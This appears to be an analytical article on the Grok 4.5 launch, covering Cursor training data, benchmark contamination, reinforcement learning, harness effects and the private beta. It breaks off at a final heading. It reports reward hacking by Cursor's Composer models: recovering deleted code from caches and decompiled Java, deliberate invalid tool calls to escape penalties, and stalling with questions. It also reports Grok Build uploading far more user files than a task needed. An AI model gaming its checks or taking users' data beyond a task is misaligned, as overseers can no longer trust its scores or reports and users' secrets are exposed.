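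Cursor's replies have mostly restated its settings. In an email that a user posted on Cursor's forum under the title *Sharing code in new privacy mode*, the company explained that the older version of Privacy Mode ruled out storing any code, while the newer one allowed some temporary storage. It said that neither Cursor nor third parties would train on the code under either version. That is a clear answer for people who had the setting on, but not for those who had it off and want to know whether their code went into Grok. When the purchase closed, Cursor published a post about cheaper and more capable models that did not discuss customer data.

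The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* later reported that Cursor engineers found a potential problem while developing Grok Bot, a personal assistant that SpaceXAI launched in August. The investigation shows that Cursor's own staff took the possibility of a leak to SpaceX seriously, but it is not evidence that confidential data went into Grok 4.5, because it arose from a different product.

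SpaceXAI had a separate problem in July with Grok Build, its own coding agent. In one test, it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The uploads included files that often hold passwords. The company promised to delete the data, though customers had no clear way to verify that. In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, The Pragmatic Engineer asked why Grok Build did not handle code as Cursor did. To make a project searchable, Cursor uploads it in small pieces, converts them into lists of numbers and discards the readable text after each request.

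In August, Cursor introduced a code-hosting service called Origin and turned it on by default for paying users. In *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, Constantin (2026) found that the company had published no data terms for the service.

### Answers from other companies' models

Many of the agents in Cursor's records run on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. In the invented bug fix, an OpenAI model might have written the second edit, and a version of Grok trained on that session would learn to imitate it. Filtering the records by model could prevent this, but SpaceXAI and Cursor have not said whether they did so for Grok 4.5.

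OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026) announced that the company would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI did not trust Cursor's new owner. It wrote that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. It did not accuse Cursor of misusing answers from OpenAI's models.

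OpenAI extended the deadline for cutting off Cursor's access to its models when it arrived, then reversed the decision on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the new agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their answers. SpaceX had renamed the Cursor editor "Grok Build" that week. When Grok 4.5 came out in July, that name referred only to SpaceXAI's own agent.

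### The CursorBench accident

The Cursor data also made Grok 4.5's results unreliable on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, whose short, loosely worded requests and hard problems are meant to resemble real work. In a footnote to the launch post, Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data. It said this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, though the exact impact was "unclear". Cursor left the benchmark out of the post, removed the snapshot from the data for future models and started work on a larger update to the test.

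This is contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, and it could have raised the score in two ways. If the snapshot contained the finished solution to a task, the model might have reproduced it from memory. If the snapshot was older than the solution, the training data would still have covered the names of the files, how they fit together and which conventions Cursor's programmers follow, so the model would have had less to work out than its competitors.

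Cursor's uncertainty about the effect is plausible. Measuring the effect properly would mean retraining the model without the snapshot and comparing the scores, which takes a lot of compute for a model this size. Comparing performance on affected tasks with performance on new tasks of similar difficulty would take less, but any difference could also come from the choice of tasks.

Handy AI accepted that the inclusion was accidental and credited Cursor for disclosing it, but argued that the model had "memorized the answers" and that the launch charts no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt. The memorization claim goes further than Cursor's footnote, which mentions a codebase, not a set of answers. The criticism of the charts is too broad, because Cursor's private code would not help much on tests that use other companies' projects.

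The accident exposes a weakness in how the companies filtered the data. Cursor failed to keep its own codebase and benchmark apart, even though it knew both. Finding test material from elsewhere is harder. Many public benchmarks use tasks from open-source projects, and developers may have worked on the same projects in Cursor, leaving records that contain the solutions.

Cursor's correction was also incomplete. The launch post leaves out CursorBench, but the chart caption on Cursor's product page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, still lists it among the results.

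## Reinforcement learning and the Grok Build harness

On 28 June Musk said that reinforcement learning was still improving Grok 4.5 and that Grok Build was becoming more effective. SpaceXAI has not published before-and-after scores for either, but Cursor has described in some detail how it trained its earlier coding models, and one benchmark, DeepSWE, gives a rough idea of how much Grok 4.5 depends on its harness.

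### One training step

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes the basic procedure. The model makes a group of separate attempts at the same coding task, and the trainer compares their scores. Each attempt runs in an environment, an isolated computer with a copy of the codebase, where the model can edit files and run commands. The task needs a checker, often a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

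Suppose the task is to repair the booking website that shows Brazilian customers their concerts a day early. The model makes eight attempts, of which two pass the tests and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25. The trainer compares each attempt with that average:

advantage of an attempt = its score − average score of the group

The two successful attempts have an advantage of +0.75 and the six failures have −0.25. The trainer then makes the model more likely to produce the tokens in the successful attempts and less likely to produce those in the failures, in proportion to the advantages. This method is standard, but SpaceXAI has not disclosed the algorithm it used for Grok 4.5.

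Comparing attempts within a group gives more weight to rare successes. If only one attempt in eight had passed, its advantage would have been +0.875, whereas if seven had passed, each of those seven would have received +0.125. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A task that the model solves 1% of the time is therefore nearly useless for training, because about 92% of groups of eight will contain no success.

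Some versions of the method also divide the advantages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores vary. Cursor left this step out of Composer 2's training because it can magnify trivial differences. If four attempts all pass, but two score 1.00 and two score 0.99 because of slightly worse style, their advantages are only ±0.005. The standard deviation is also 0.005, so dividing by it turns the advantages into ±1, the same values that two passes and two outright failures would produce.

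Another problem is that a long attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens but receive only a single score at the end. Cursor gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool, sees the error and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final score, so training on that score does little to discourage it. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with written hints meant to correct such errors where they occurred.

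Failed attempts can also contain useful work. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training another coding model by giving partial credit to attempts that passed some of the tests. This lets a model learn from tasks it cannot yet finish, though it may also reward passing the easy tests and neglecting the hard one.

### What SpaceXAI and Cursor disclosed

SpaceXAI wrote in its launch post that the reinforcement learning covered "hundreds of thousands of tasks", mostly multi-step software engineering and other technical work. The training used both automated and model-based grading. Automated grading suits code, which either passes its tests or fails. Another language model can judge work that may have many acceptable versions, such as a report or a financial model, against written criteria. The SpaceXAI model card also mentions "human and synthetic reward signals", so people's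 judgements played some part.

Some attempts ran for many hours. Waiting for the slowest one before each update would leave GPUs idle, so SpaceXAI let training continue while attempts were still under way. But the weights may change several times before an attempt ends, in which case the trainer learns from the behaviour of an older model. For Composer 2, Cursor reduced this mismatch by updating the model's weights during attempts. SpaceXAI has not explained how it handled the mismatch for Grok 4.5.

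Finding enough suitable tasks becomes harder as a model improves. Composer 2.5 eventually solved most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. In one technique, an agent deleted a feature from a working codebase with many tests while keeping the rest functional. The model then had to rebuild the feature, and the existing tests checked the result.

For Grok 4.5, Cursor extended this kind of automation. An engineer specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor wanted problems that even the leading models failed. It wrote that some environments would have taken teams of hundreds of engineers months to build, but it did not say how many environments the agents produced or how many were faulty.

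The agents that build these environments can make mistakes in the grader as well as in the task. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, also used agents to build environments for GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. Cursor has not described what its own agents tested.

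Musk's claim that reinforcement learning was still improving the model in June is plausible. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose as Cursor's Composer 2 model was trained this way. Cursor took this as a sign that the model was learning to solve new problems as well as becoming more reliable. Some researchers argue instead that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve with several tries, which would limit the gains from continuing.

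### Rewarding short solutions

SpaceXAI wrote that it had focused on "per-token intelligence" without defining the phrase. It presumably means getting more useful work out of each token, and Cursor had already trained Composer 2 for something similar by subtracting a penalty for effort from the score:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, increasing x from 0 to 3 adds 2 to the penalty, while increasing it from 99 to 102 adds only about 0.3. An unnecessary step therefore raises the penalty much more on a quick repair than on a job with hundreds of steps, where the model may need to explore.

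The length penalty has its clearest effect on tasks the model already solves every time. All the attempts are correct, so they differ mainly in length. The long ones score below the group average, and the trainer makes them less likely. If the penalty is too strong, the model may learn to stop before checking its work.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Grok 4.5 used an average of 1.9 million tokens per coding task in Grok Build, compared with 6.2 million for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness, Codex. A length penalty may explain part of the difference. The harnesses may explain another part, because they determine how much text the model reads at each step.

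### Weak checkers and reward hacking

The trainer can only reward what the checker measures. If the tests for the booking website covered only customers in Brazil, adding one day to every date would earn the full reward, even though it would break the site for customers in London. After enough such tasks, the model would learn to make superficial repairs.

A related problem is reward hacking, in which the model gets a good score through a shortcut that the task's designers did not intend. Cursor set the deleted-feature tasks to teach Composer 2.5 to write the missing code, but the model found several shortcuts. In one case, it found a leftover cache from a Python type-checking program, worked out the file format and recovered a deleted function's signature, meaning its name and inputs. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor discovered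 the shortcuts with the help of monitoring agents.

Scoring rules can also encourage bad behaviour. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Composer on the reactions of Cursor's users. At first, the team discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could not receive a negative score. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

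The same team later found that Composer was asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply if the team had not changed the reward.

SpaceXAI has not published similar examples from Grok 4.5's training. The training used hundreds of thousands of tasks, many of them probably built by agents, so some of the checkers were almost certainly faulty. Their effect depends on how many the companies caught before the model learned from them.

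### What the harness does

Grok Build runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and Grok 4.5 became its default model. Grok Build sends the model the user's request and a list of tools for tasks such as searching the project, editing a file or running a command. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call in its reply.

A tool call is only text in an agreed format. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains on his blog that a model produces such calls because its training included many examples of the format. In the booking example, the model might write the editing tool's name, a file path, the line to replace and the new line. The harness checks these details before making the edit. If the old line does not match the file, the harness returns an error and the model usually tries again. The exchange normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

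Harnesses differ in their tools and in the formats they require. For an edit, one may require the old text and its replacement, while another requires a patch, a list of added and removed lines. They also differ in how they shorten a long conversation when it approaches the limit of what the model can read. A model that makes many formatting errors in an unfamiliar harness loses time retrying. Cursor found that the errors also stay in the conversation, use up tokens and make the model's later decisions worse.

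Cursor trained Composer 2 in the harness that its customers use, and ran a separate copy of its production servers so that the tools would behave the same way. A model trained like this adapts to particular tools and may do worse without them. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani describes models as coupled to their training harness, but also cites Opus 4.6, which scored far lower on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark in Anthropic's Claude Code, its familiar harness, than in a custom one.

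Other comparisons also give mixed results:

- Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models consistently did better in Codex than in a bare terminal harness. The gap was 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the newer GPT-5.4.
- On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness, compared with the 73.0% its developer reported. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-5 did slightly better in Cursor's harness than in its developer's own test, by 59.6% to 56.2%.
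- The Belgian research institute imec ran two models in three harnesses on 64 coding tasks, and every combination solved between 44% and 53%. That range amounts to about six tasks.

The harness can matter, but its effect depends on the model and the test. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* therefore treats each entry in its ranking as a combination of model, harness and settings.

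Testing Musk's claim about Grok Build would require running the same model in successive versions of the harness, which later rankings do not do. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Grok Build* gives Grok Build 42 and Claude Code 58 on the index introduced in November. By then Grok Build was running Grok 4.7 and Claude Code was running Claude Fable 5.2, and the index used different tests from those used in July.

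### The two DeepSWE results

DeepSWE, made by the data company Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks in 91 open-source projects. Datacurve commissioned new tasks instead of collecting old bug fixes, so that models could not have seen the solutions in training. According to Epoch AI, each model attempts every task four times at each setting, and the leaderboard reports the share of attempts that pass, counting timeouts as failures.

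SpaceXAI's model card gives two sets of DeepSWE scores. Artificial Analysis ran version 1.0 with each model in its developer's harness, so Grok 4.5 used Grok Build and Opus 4.8 used Claude Code. Datacurve ran version 1.1 with every model in mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench describes as a simple loop with just a bash shell, a standard program for running typed commands. The middle column of the table shows Datacurve's earlier results for version 1.0 in mini-SWE-agent, taken from its release notes, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026).

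| Model | Version 1.0, own harness | Version 1.0, mini-SWE-agent | Version 1.1, mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | – | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 70% | 67% |

Between the first and last columns, Grok 4.5 fell 9 points while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each rose about 3. Grok led Opus by 6 points in the first test and trailed it by 6 in the second. The harness, the benchmark version and the tester all changed between the two tests. Grok 4.5 may rely on Grok Build more than its rivals rely on their own harnesses, but the other two changes could also explain the shift.

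Version 1.1 kept the same tasks but changed how Datacurve graded them. The agent must now commit its work to the project's version history. The grader copies only the committed changes into a fresh, isolated container and runs the tests there. Agents can no longer pass by tampering with the test software, but a correct repair now fails if the agent does not commit it. Datacurve also fixed some outdated software dependencies and removed unreliable tests.

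The middle column helps separate these effects for the other two models. GPT-5.5 gained nearly 6 points from the change of harness and tester, then lost 3 from the change of version. Opus 4.8 gained about 2 points from the first change and 1 from the second. Datacurve had already moved to version 1.1 when Grok 4.5 came out, so Grok has no score in that column.

Datacurve ran ten combinations of model and effort setting in both versions, and the changes in score ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 9.1. If the new version's effect on Grok 4.5 was within that range, the change of harness and tester lowered its score by between 5 and 18 points. A harness effect is therefore likely, but it is not proven, because none of the ten combinations included a Grok model and Grok may have been unusually bad at committing its work.

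Chance may also account for part of the 9-point fall, but probably not all of it. Datacurve's published margins of error for the three leading models in version 1.1 range from 2 to 6 points. *Claude CodeとGrok Build*, a comparison page Artificial Analysis published in August, lists Grok 4.5 at 60% on version 1.0, two points below the figure in SpaceXAI's model card.

The same page has another hint that the harness affects DeepSWE scores. GLM-5.2 scored 29% in Claude Code, a harness built for another company's models, compared with 44% in mini-SWE-agent on version 1.1. The 15-point difference is larger than any Datacurve found from changing the version alone, although the two runs may have used different effort settings.

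Datacurve chose a common harness to show differences between the models themselves. Shi (2026), an engineer at the company, reported in the talk *DeepSWE* that mini-SWE-agent performed about as well as the developers' own harnesses. The check covered only ten tasks from a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, so it could easily have missed a 9-point effect on one model.

If Grok 4.5 does lose points outside Grok Build, reinforcement learning may have tuned it to Grok Build's tools, or Grok Build may be a good harness that would help other models too. SpaceXAI has not said which harness it used in training. Running Opus 4.8 in Grok Build would help show which explanation is right, and running Grok 4.5 in both harnesses on version 1.1 would show how large the effect is. Until someone runs these tests, the 62% score is the better guide for programmers who use Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and the 53%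 score is better for those who connect it to a simple agent of their own.

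## The private test at SpaceX and Tesla and the public release

Musk's post of 28 June is the earliest public record of the beta. He wrote that Grok 4.5 "is now in private beta", so the test may have begun that day or somewhat earlier. AskFuzz gave 28 June as the starting date, but that is only the date of the post. If the test did begin that day, staff at SpaceX and Tesla had the model for ten days before the public did.

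Tesla's engineers were used to such trials. Electrek's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200/week except for Grok*, drawing on reporting by The Information, describes them as early testers of unreleased versions of Grok and of Cursor's Composer. Andrew Milich, a product lead at xAI, ran the feedback discussions in Tesla's internal Teams channels. The trials had gone on for months by July, but most must have involved older models, because V9 finished pretraining only in late May.

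### The "customers" in the beta

When Musk announced the public release in July, he cited strong positive feedback from "customers in our beta test program". He did not name the customers or say how many there were.

Musk had identified only SpaceX and Tesla as testers, and the word "customers" fits neither well. SpaceX's engineers were testing their own employer's product. Tesla could be a paying customer, but it had also invested $2 billion in xAI, according to Electrek. Musk may have let outside companies into the beta after 28 June, or counted some of Cursor's users, but he mentioned neither. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) opened by stating the positive feedback as fact, though its only source was Musk.

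### Accounts from inside the companies

The available employee accounts are anonymous and describe which models people preferred, not what they used Grok 4.5 for. Four people told The Information that Grok was unpopular among Tesla staff and that many used Anthropic's Claude instead. Tesla's internal AI platform, Bottle Rocket, offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200 per week*.

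SpaceX had a similar problem. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Even some xAI staff wrote code with Claude. That was in April, before V9 existed, and the comments from Tesla probably also reflect experience with older versions. They show that Grok 4.5 had a poor reputation to overcome, but are weak evidence about the model itself.

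Musk gave a more favourable account after the release. According to BASENOR's *Grok 4.5 Explained* (2026), he said that engineers at Tesla and SpaceX found the model "genuinely useful". He did not describe any of their tasks.

Some reports described the work in more detail, but none cited a source at either company. Noqta said engineering and manufacturing teams were using the beta, and credited its story to the website Crypto Briefing. AskFuzz mentioned rocket trajectories and car manufacturing, and relied on NDTV Profit's report of Musk's post. Both descriptions are only reasonable guesses about what such companies might test. BASENOR, which sells Tesla accessories, told Tesla owners in *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta at Tesla and SpaceX* (2026) that the beta pointed to a better assistant in their cars, but Musk's post did not mention cars.

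### What an in-house test can reveal

A private beta is a good way to find faults that benchmarks miss. Benchmark tasks come with a clear description and a checker, while an engineer's request may be vague, depend on a decision made in a meeting, or involve an old program that only one department uses. Private code also has an advantage over public test problems, because the model is much less likely to have seen the solution in training.

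Such a test can also expose problems with tools. Suppose an engineer asks Grok 4.5 to change the software that controls a factory robot. The model may write a correct change but fail to start the company's own build system, which turns the code into a working program. The developer could tell from a log of the session whether to fix the harness, the instructions or the model.

Developers can also only partly simulate load. When hundreds of people use a model at once, their conversations compete for memory on the same GPUs. GitHub (2026) lists a context window, the most text the model can consider at once, of up to 500,000 tokens for Grok 4.5, so a few engineers who load whole codebases can strain the system more than many who ask short questions. Still, the staff of two companies cannot reproduce the demand of a public launch.

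An in-house test can also miss faults that matter only to outsiders. Grok Build's excessive uploads of users' files, which became known in July, may be an example. At SpaceX, such uploads would have gone to the company's own servers, so engineers there had less reason to notice or object.

In August, Musk told staff that SpaceX planned to train Grok on the "sum total" of its information, including what employees produce (Fortune, 2026). It is not known whether SpaceXAI had already trained on sessions from the June beta.

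### Why it cannot settle the comparison with Opus

Engineers who are free to choose a model may use a cheap, fast one for routine jobs and save difficult ones for a model they trust more. Musk recommended something close to this after the release. He conceded that Anthropic's Fable 5 was better but added that "most tasks don't require Fable-level capability", according to Electrek's *Musk tells Tesla staff to switch to Grok*.

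This habit can make the weaker model look stronger. In the following invented example, each model receives 100 tasks:

| Model | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 76% |
| Rival | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58% |

The rival does better on both easy and hard tasks, but Grok leads by 18 points overall because it received mostly easy ones. Grok's users would also have more successes to report, and their positive feedback would be sincere.

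A fair test would assign tasks to models at random and have someone judge the results without knowing which model produced them. It would also need many tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is:

tasks per model ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With Grok 4.5's score of 62.0% and Opus 4.8's 55.8% on the first version of DeepSWE, this comes to about 980 tasks for each model. Giving both models the same tasks would usually reduce the number. Tesla had the rival models on its own platform and could have run such a trial, but neither company has published any results from the beta.

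The testers' position is another source of bias. An engineer may hesitate to criticise a product that the chief executive is promoting, especially in signed comments. Two days after the release, Musk sent Tesla staff a memo asking them to switch to Grok "when possible" because of its lower token costs, and to email him their feedback directly. After reports of the memo, he wrote on X that he had only asked Tesla and SpaceX to try Grok 4.5, "not use it no matter what", as BASENOR quotes him. He said they should keep using other models where those did better. This is compatible with the memo, since "when possible" allowed exceptions, but an employee could easily have taken the memo as an instruction.

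Tesla's spending rules also favoured Grok. From 6 July, employees needed approval to spend more than $200 a week on AI, but The Information reported that beta versions of xAI products did not count towards the limit. Some software engineers had been using thousands of dollars' worth of tokens each week. For the last two days of the beta, they could use Grok 4.5 freely, while their use of Claude counted towards the limit. Any rise in Grok's use on those days would be poor evidence of its quality.

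GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, had no such tie to Musk. When it added Grok 4.5 to its coding assistant, Copilot, on 28 July, it reported strong results in its own tests of terminal-based coding. It found the model especially good at using several tools in parallel and taking direct action. This is better evidence of the model's usefulness than Musk's account of the beta, although GitHub also had a product to promote and gave no scores.

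### Published tests of engineering work

In its model card, SpaceXAI reports three benchmarks of design work that resemble some of what engineers do at SpaceX and Tesla. The scores for two of them are:

| Model | 3DCodeBench | CAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 49.8% | 88.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.0% | 88.2% |
| Fable 5 | 43.7% | 88.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 84.9% |

3DCodeBench tests whether a model can write code that builds a 3D object. To make a spiral staircase, for example, the program might create one step, then add copies, each raised and turned a little more. The score depends on whether the code runs and how closely the shape matches the target. The objects are meant for graphics software, so a good score does not show that a part would be strong enough to use or possible to manufacture.

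Grok 4.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 2.8 points on this test. SpaceXAI gives no margin of error or number of tasks, so the lead may be due to chance. Fable 5 is the stronger model in general but scores below Opus 4.8 here, so the benchmark seems to measure a fairly narrow skill.

CAD-Bench is closer to mechanical engineering. It covers parametric computer-aided design, in which rules link a part's dimensions. If an engineer lengthens a bracket with a bolt hole at each end, the holes can move with the ends and keep their diameter. The benchmark includes tasks unlike those likely to be in a model's training data. Grok 4.5 trails Opus 4.8 by 0.1 points, effectively a tie, and only 0.4 points separate the top three models. The result supports Musk's description of Grok 4.5 as "close to" Opus, but the benchmark hardly distinguishes between the leading models.

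The remaining benchmark, EEBench, covers electrical engineering and chip design. Models design circuits and other hardware, and the grader checks whether the designs are physically correct and work as intended. SpaceXAI plotted results from the benchmark's public leaderboard against the number of tokens each model wrote per task, but did not print the scores. The best position on the chart is the top left, where models score high with few tokens.

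These tests cover only a small part of the work at either company. They do not include calculating a rocket's trajectory, predicting how a part will behave under heat and stress, or finding the cause of a fault on a production line.

### From two or three weeks to six

In late May, Musk expected to release the model in two to three weeks. That meant between 8 and 15 June, counting from 25 May, when he announced the end of V9's training. The public release came 44 days after that announcement, or just over six weeks. BASENOR puts the end of training a day later, on 26 May.

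xAI was still aiming for the middle of June when it published an update on 5 June, but the target was a beta, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Developer Tools News* (2026). Measured against 15 June, even the private beta was about two weeks late.

Training on the Cursor data probably took only days, though preparing the data may have taken longer. Reinforcement learning, which was still under way on 28 June, is a more likely cause of the delay. Each extra week of training could improve the model but also delay the release.

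In his final announcement, Musk wrote that the model would be available "tomorrow", which PYMNTS took to mean Thursday 9 July. According to the post's ID number, he posted it at 06:21 UTC on 8 July, when it was still 11:21 p.m. on 7 July in California. SpaceXAI released the model later on the 8th.

### Where people could use it

SpaceXAI aimed the launch at programmers and businesses. It opened its coding agent and developer console on the first day. Cursor offered the model on every plan, with double the usual allowance for the first week. Handy AI also lists OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway, services that give developers access to many companies' models.

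| Channel | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok Build, SpaceXAI's console and API | 8 July |
| Cursor, all plans | 8 July |
| OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway | 8 July |
| SpaceXAI's products and API in the EU | Expected in mid-July |
| GitHub Copilot | 28 July |
| Grok's web and mobile apps, Grok on X | "At a later date" |

The model card also lists Cloudflare, Snowflake and Databricks among the services that carried the model in July. It includes add-ins for Microsoft Word, PowerPoint and Excel that used Grok 4.5 by default.

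Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reported that customers in the EU would get access later, in mid-July. One possible reason for the delay is the paperwork that the EU's AI Act requires, including the summary of training data that xAI filed.

People who used Grok as a chatbot also had to wait, and SpaceXAI gave them no date. The Grok app's average daily audience had fallen 28% since April, according to figures from the analytics firm Apptopia that PYMNTS cited. A better model might have helped, but serving one as large as V9 to the app's many free users would be expensive, whereas programmers and businesses pay for the tokens they use.

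## How SpaceXAI's own tests compare Grok 4.5 with Opus

SpaceXAI published scores to support Musk's comparison only after releasing the model. It gave a few in its launch post of 8 July and many more in a model card dated 14 July, which it revised on 20 July. The revised card compares Grok 4.5 with Opus 4.8 on ten tests of coding and data work, not counting DeepSWE and the engineering tests. Grok scored higher on seven and Opus on three, but most of the gaps are small, and in several cases the two scores come from different testers.

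### What the tests ask

SpaceXAI wrote one of the ten tests, FalseClaimBench, and outside groups wrote the others. Each asks the model to do a particular kind of work:

- **SWE-Bench Pro:** fix a bug or add a feature in a real software project, usually by changing several files.
- **SWE-Bench Multilingual:** do similar repairs in projects written in a range of programming languages.
- **Terminal-Bench 2.1:** complete jobs such as system administration or data processing by typing commands.
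- **APEX-SWE**, from the data company Mercor: connect several online services into a working system, or trace a failure from logs and dashboards and fix it.
- **SWE-Marathon:** carry out a whole project, such as building a compiler or a copy of the chat program Slack.
- **FrontierSWE**, from the company Proximal: work for up to 20 hours on a problem that would stretch a human expert.
- **ProgramBench:** rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy, without seeing the source code.
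- **SWE-Atlas-QnA:** answer questions about a codebase without changing it.
- **RelBench:** make forecasts or recommendations from a database of linked tables.
- **FalseClaimBench:** report truthfully which edits, fixes and commands it carried out.

Most of the scores are the percentage of tasks a model got right. The ProgramBench score is instead the share of small checks that the rebuilt program passes, because no model in the card fully rebuilt more than 0.5% of the programs. FrontierSWE awards partial credit and ranks models by "dominance", which SpaceXAI describes as a win rate against a random baseline.

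| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Who ran it | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7% | 69.2% | 80.4% | SpaceXAI or Cursor (Grok), Anthropic (Claude) | Not named |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 78.0% | 84.4% | – | Cursor (Grok), Anthropic (Opus) | Not named |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3% | 78.9% | 84.3% | SpaceXAI (Grok), others (Claude) | Grok Build for Grok |
| APEX-SWE | 51.2% | 47.3% (high) | 54.8% | Mercor | Mercor's |
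| SWE-Marathon | 29% | 26% | 24% | Not stated | Not named |
| FrontierSWE | 78% | 73% | 89% | Public leaderboard | Grok's command-line tool for Grok |
| ProgramBench | 57.2% | 57.1% (xhigh) | – | Not stated | Not named |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 84% | 82% | 83% | Probably Artificial Analysis | Not named |
| RelBench | 38.4% | 40.7% | – | Not stated | Not named |
| FalseClaimBench | 84% | 59% | – | SpaceXAI | Not named |

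Every Grok score is for the "high" effort setting. Opus ran at "max" except where the table notes otherwise. Fable 5 ran at "max", with Opus 4.8 as a fallback to answer any request that Fable's safety filter blocked.

Companies use these labels differently. "High" is the default for Opus 4.8, and Anthropic offers two higher settings, xhigh and max, that use more tokens to get better results. According to SpaceXAI's launch post, Grok wrote an average of 15,954 tokens per SWE-Bench Pro task, while Opus at max wrote 67,020. Opus scored 4.5 points higher using about four times as many tokens.

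Customers who leave Opus on its default setting can expect lower scores than the card shows. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for Cursor, Jain reports that Opus 4.8 scored 3 to 8 points lower on SWE-Bench Multilingual at high effort than at max, depending on the harness.

### Scores from different testers

A comparison is most reliable when one tester runs both models under the same conditions. Mercor did this for APEX-SWE. Artificial Analysis probably did it for SWE-Atlas-QnA, since SpaceXAI cites the Artificial Analysis website for that test. For SWE-Bench Pro, Cursor used rival developers' self-reported scores. This common practice prevents a company from making a competitor look bad by running the competitor's model carelessly, but the harness, instructions and time limits may differ from those used for Grok.

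On Terminal-Bench, SpaceXAI lists 78.9% for both Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's system card gives them 74.6% and 66.1%. According to SpaceXAI's footnote, figures may come from public leaderboards as well as system cards, so a different harness may explain the higher numbers. The identical scores could also be a mistake, since Anthropic found the two models 8.5 points apart. SpaceXAI does not seem to have picked low scores for its rivals, because Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8 would have increased Grok's lead from 4.4 points to 8.7.

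SpaceXAI doesn't name the harnesses it used, which is a particular problem for SWE-Marathon. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran some models in two harnesses and found that the same model could use 12 times as many tokens in one as in the other. SpaceXAI states only that its scores cover the full set of tasks.

SpaceXAI appears to have copied the wrong APEX-SWE score for Opus 4.8. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 100 integration tasks, in which the model builds a system that links several services, and 100 observability tasks, in which it diagnoses a failure. SpaceXAI gives Opus 4.8's overall score as 47.3%, which matches the integration score in Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents*, but Mercor gives the overall score as 45.3%.

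| Model | Integration | Observability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 65.0% | 37.3% | 51.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.3% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| Fable 5 (July) | 59.3% | 50.3% | 54.8% |

The mistake hurt SpaceXAI's own case by understating Grok's lead, which was 5.9 points, not 3.9. Each model also led on one half of the test. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reports that Grok's integration score was the highest Mercor had recorded for any model. Opus was 6 points better at finding faults. Teams could reasonably disagree about which model is stronger, depending on whether they mostly build new systems or keep old ones running.

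### How to read a small gap

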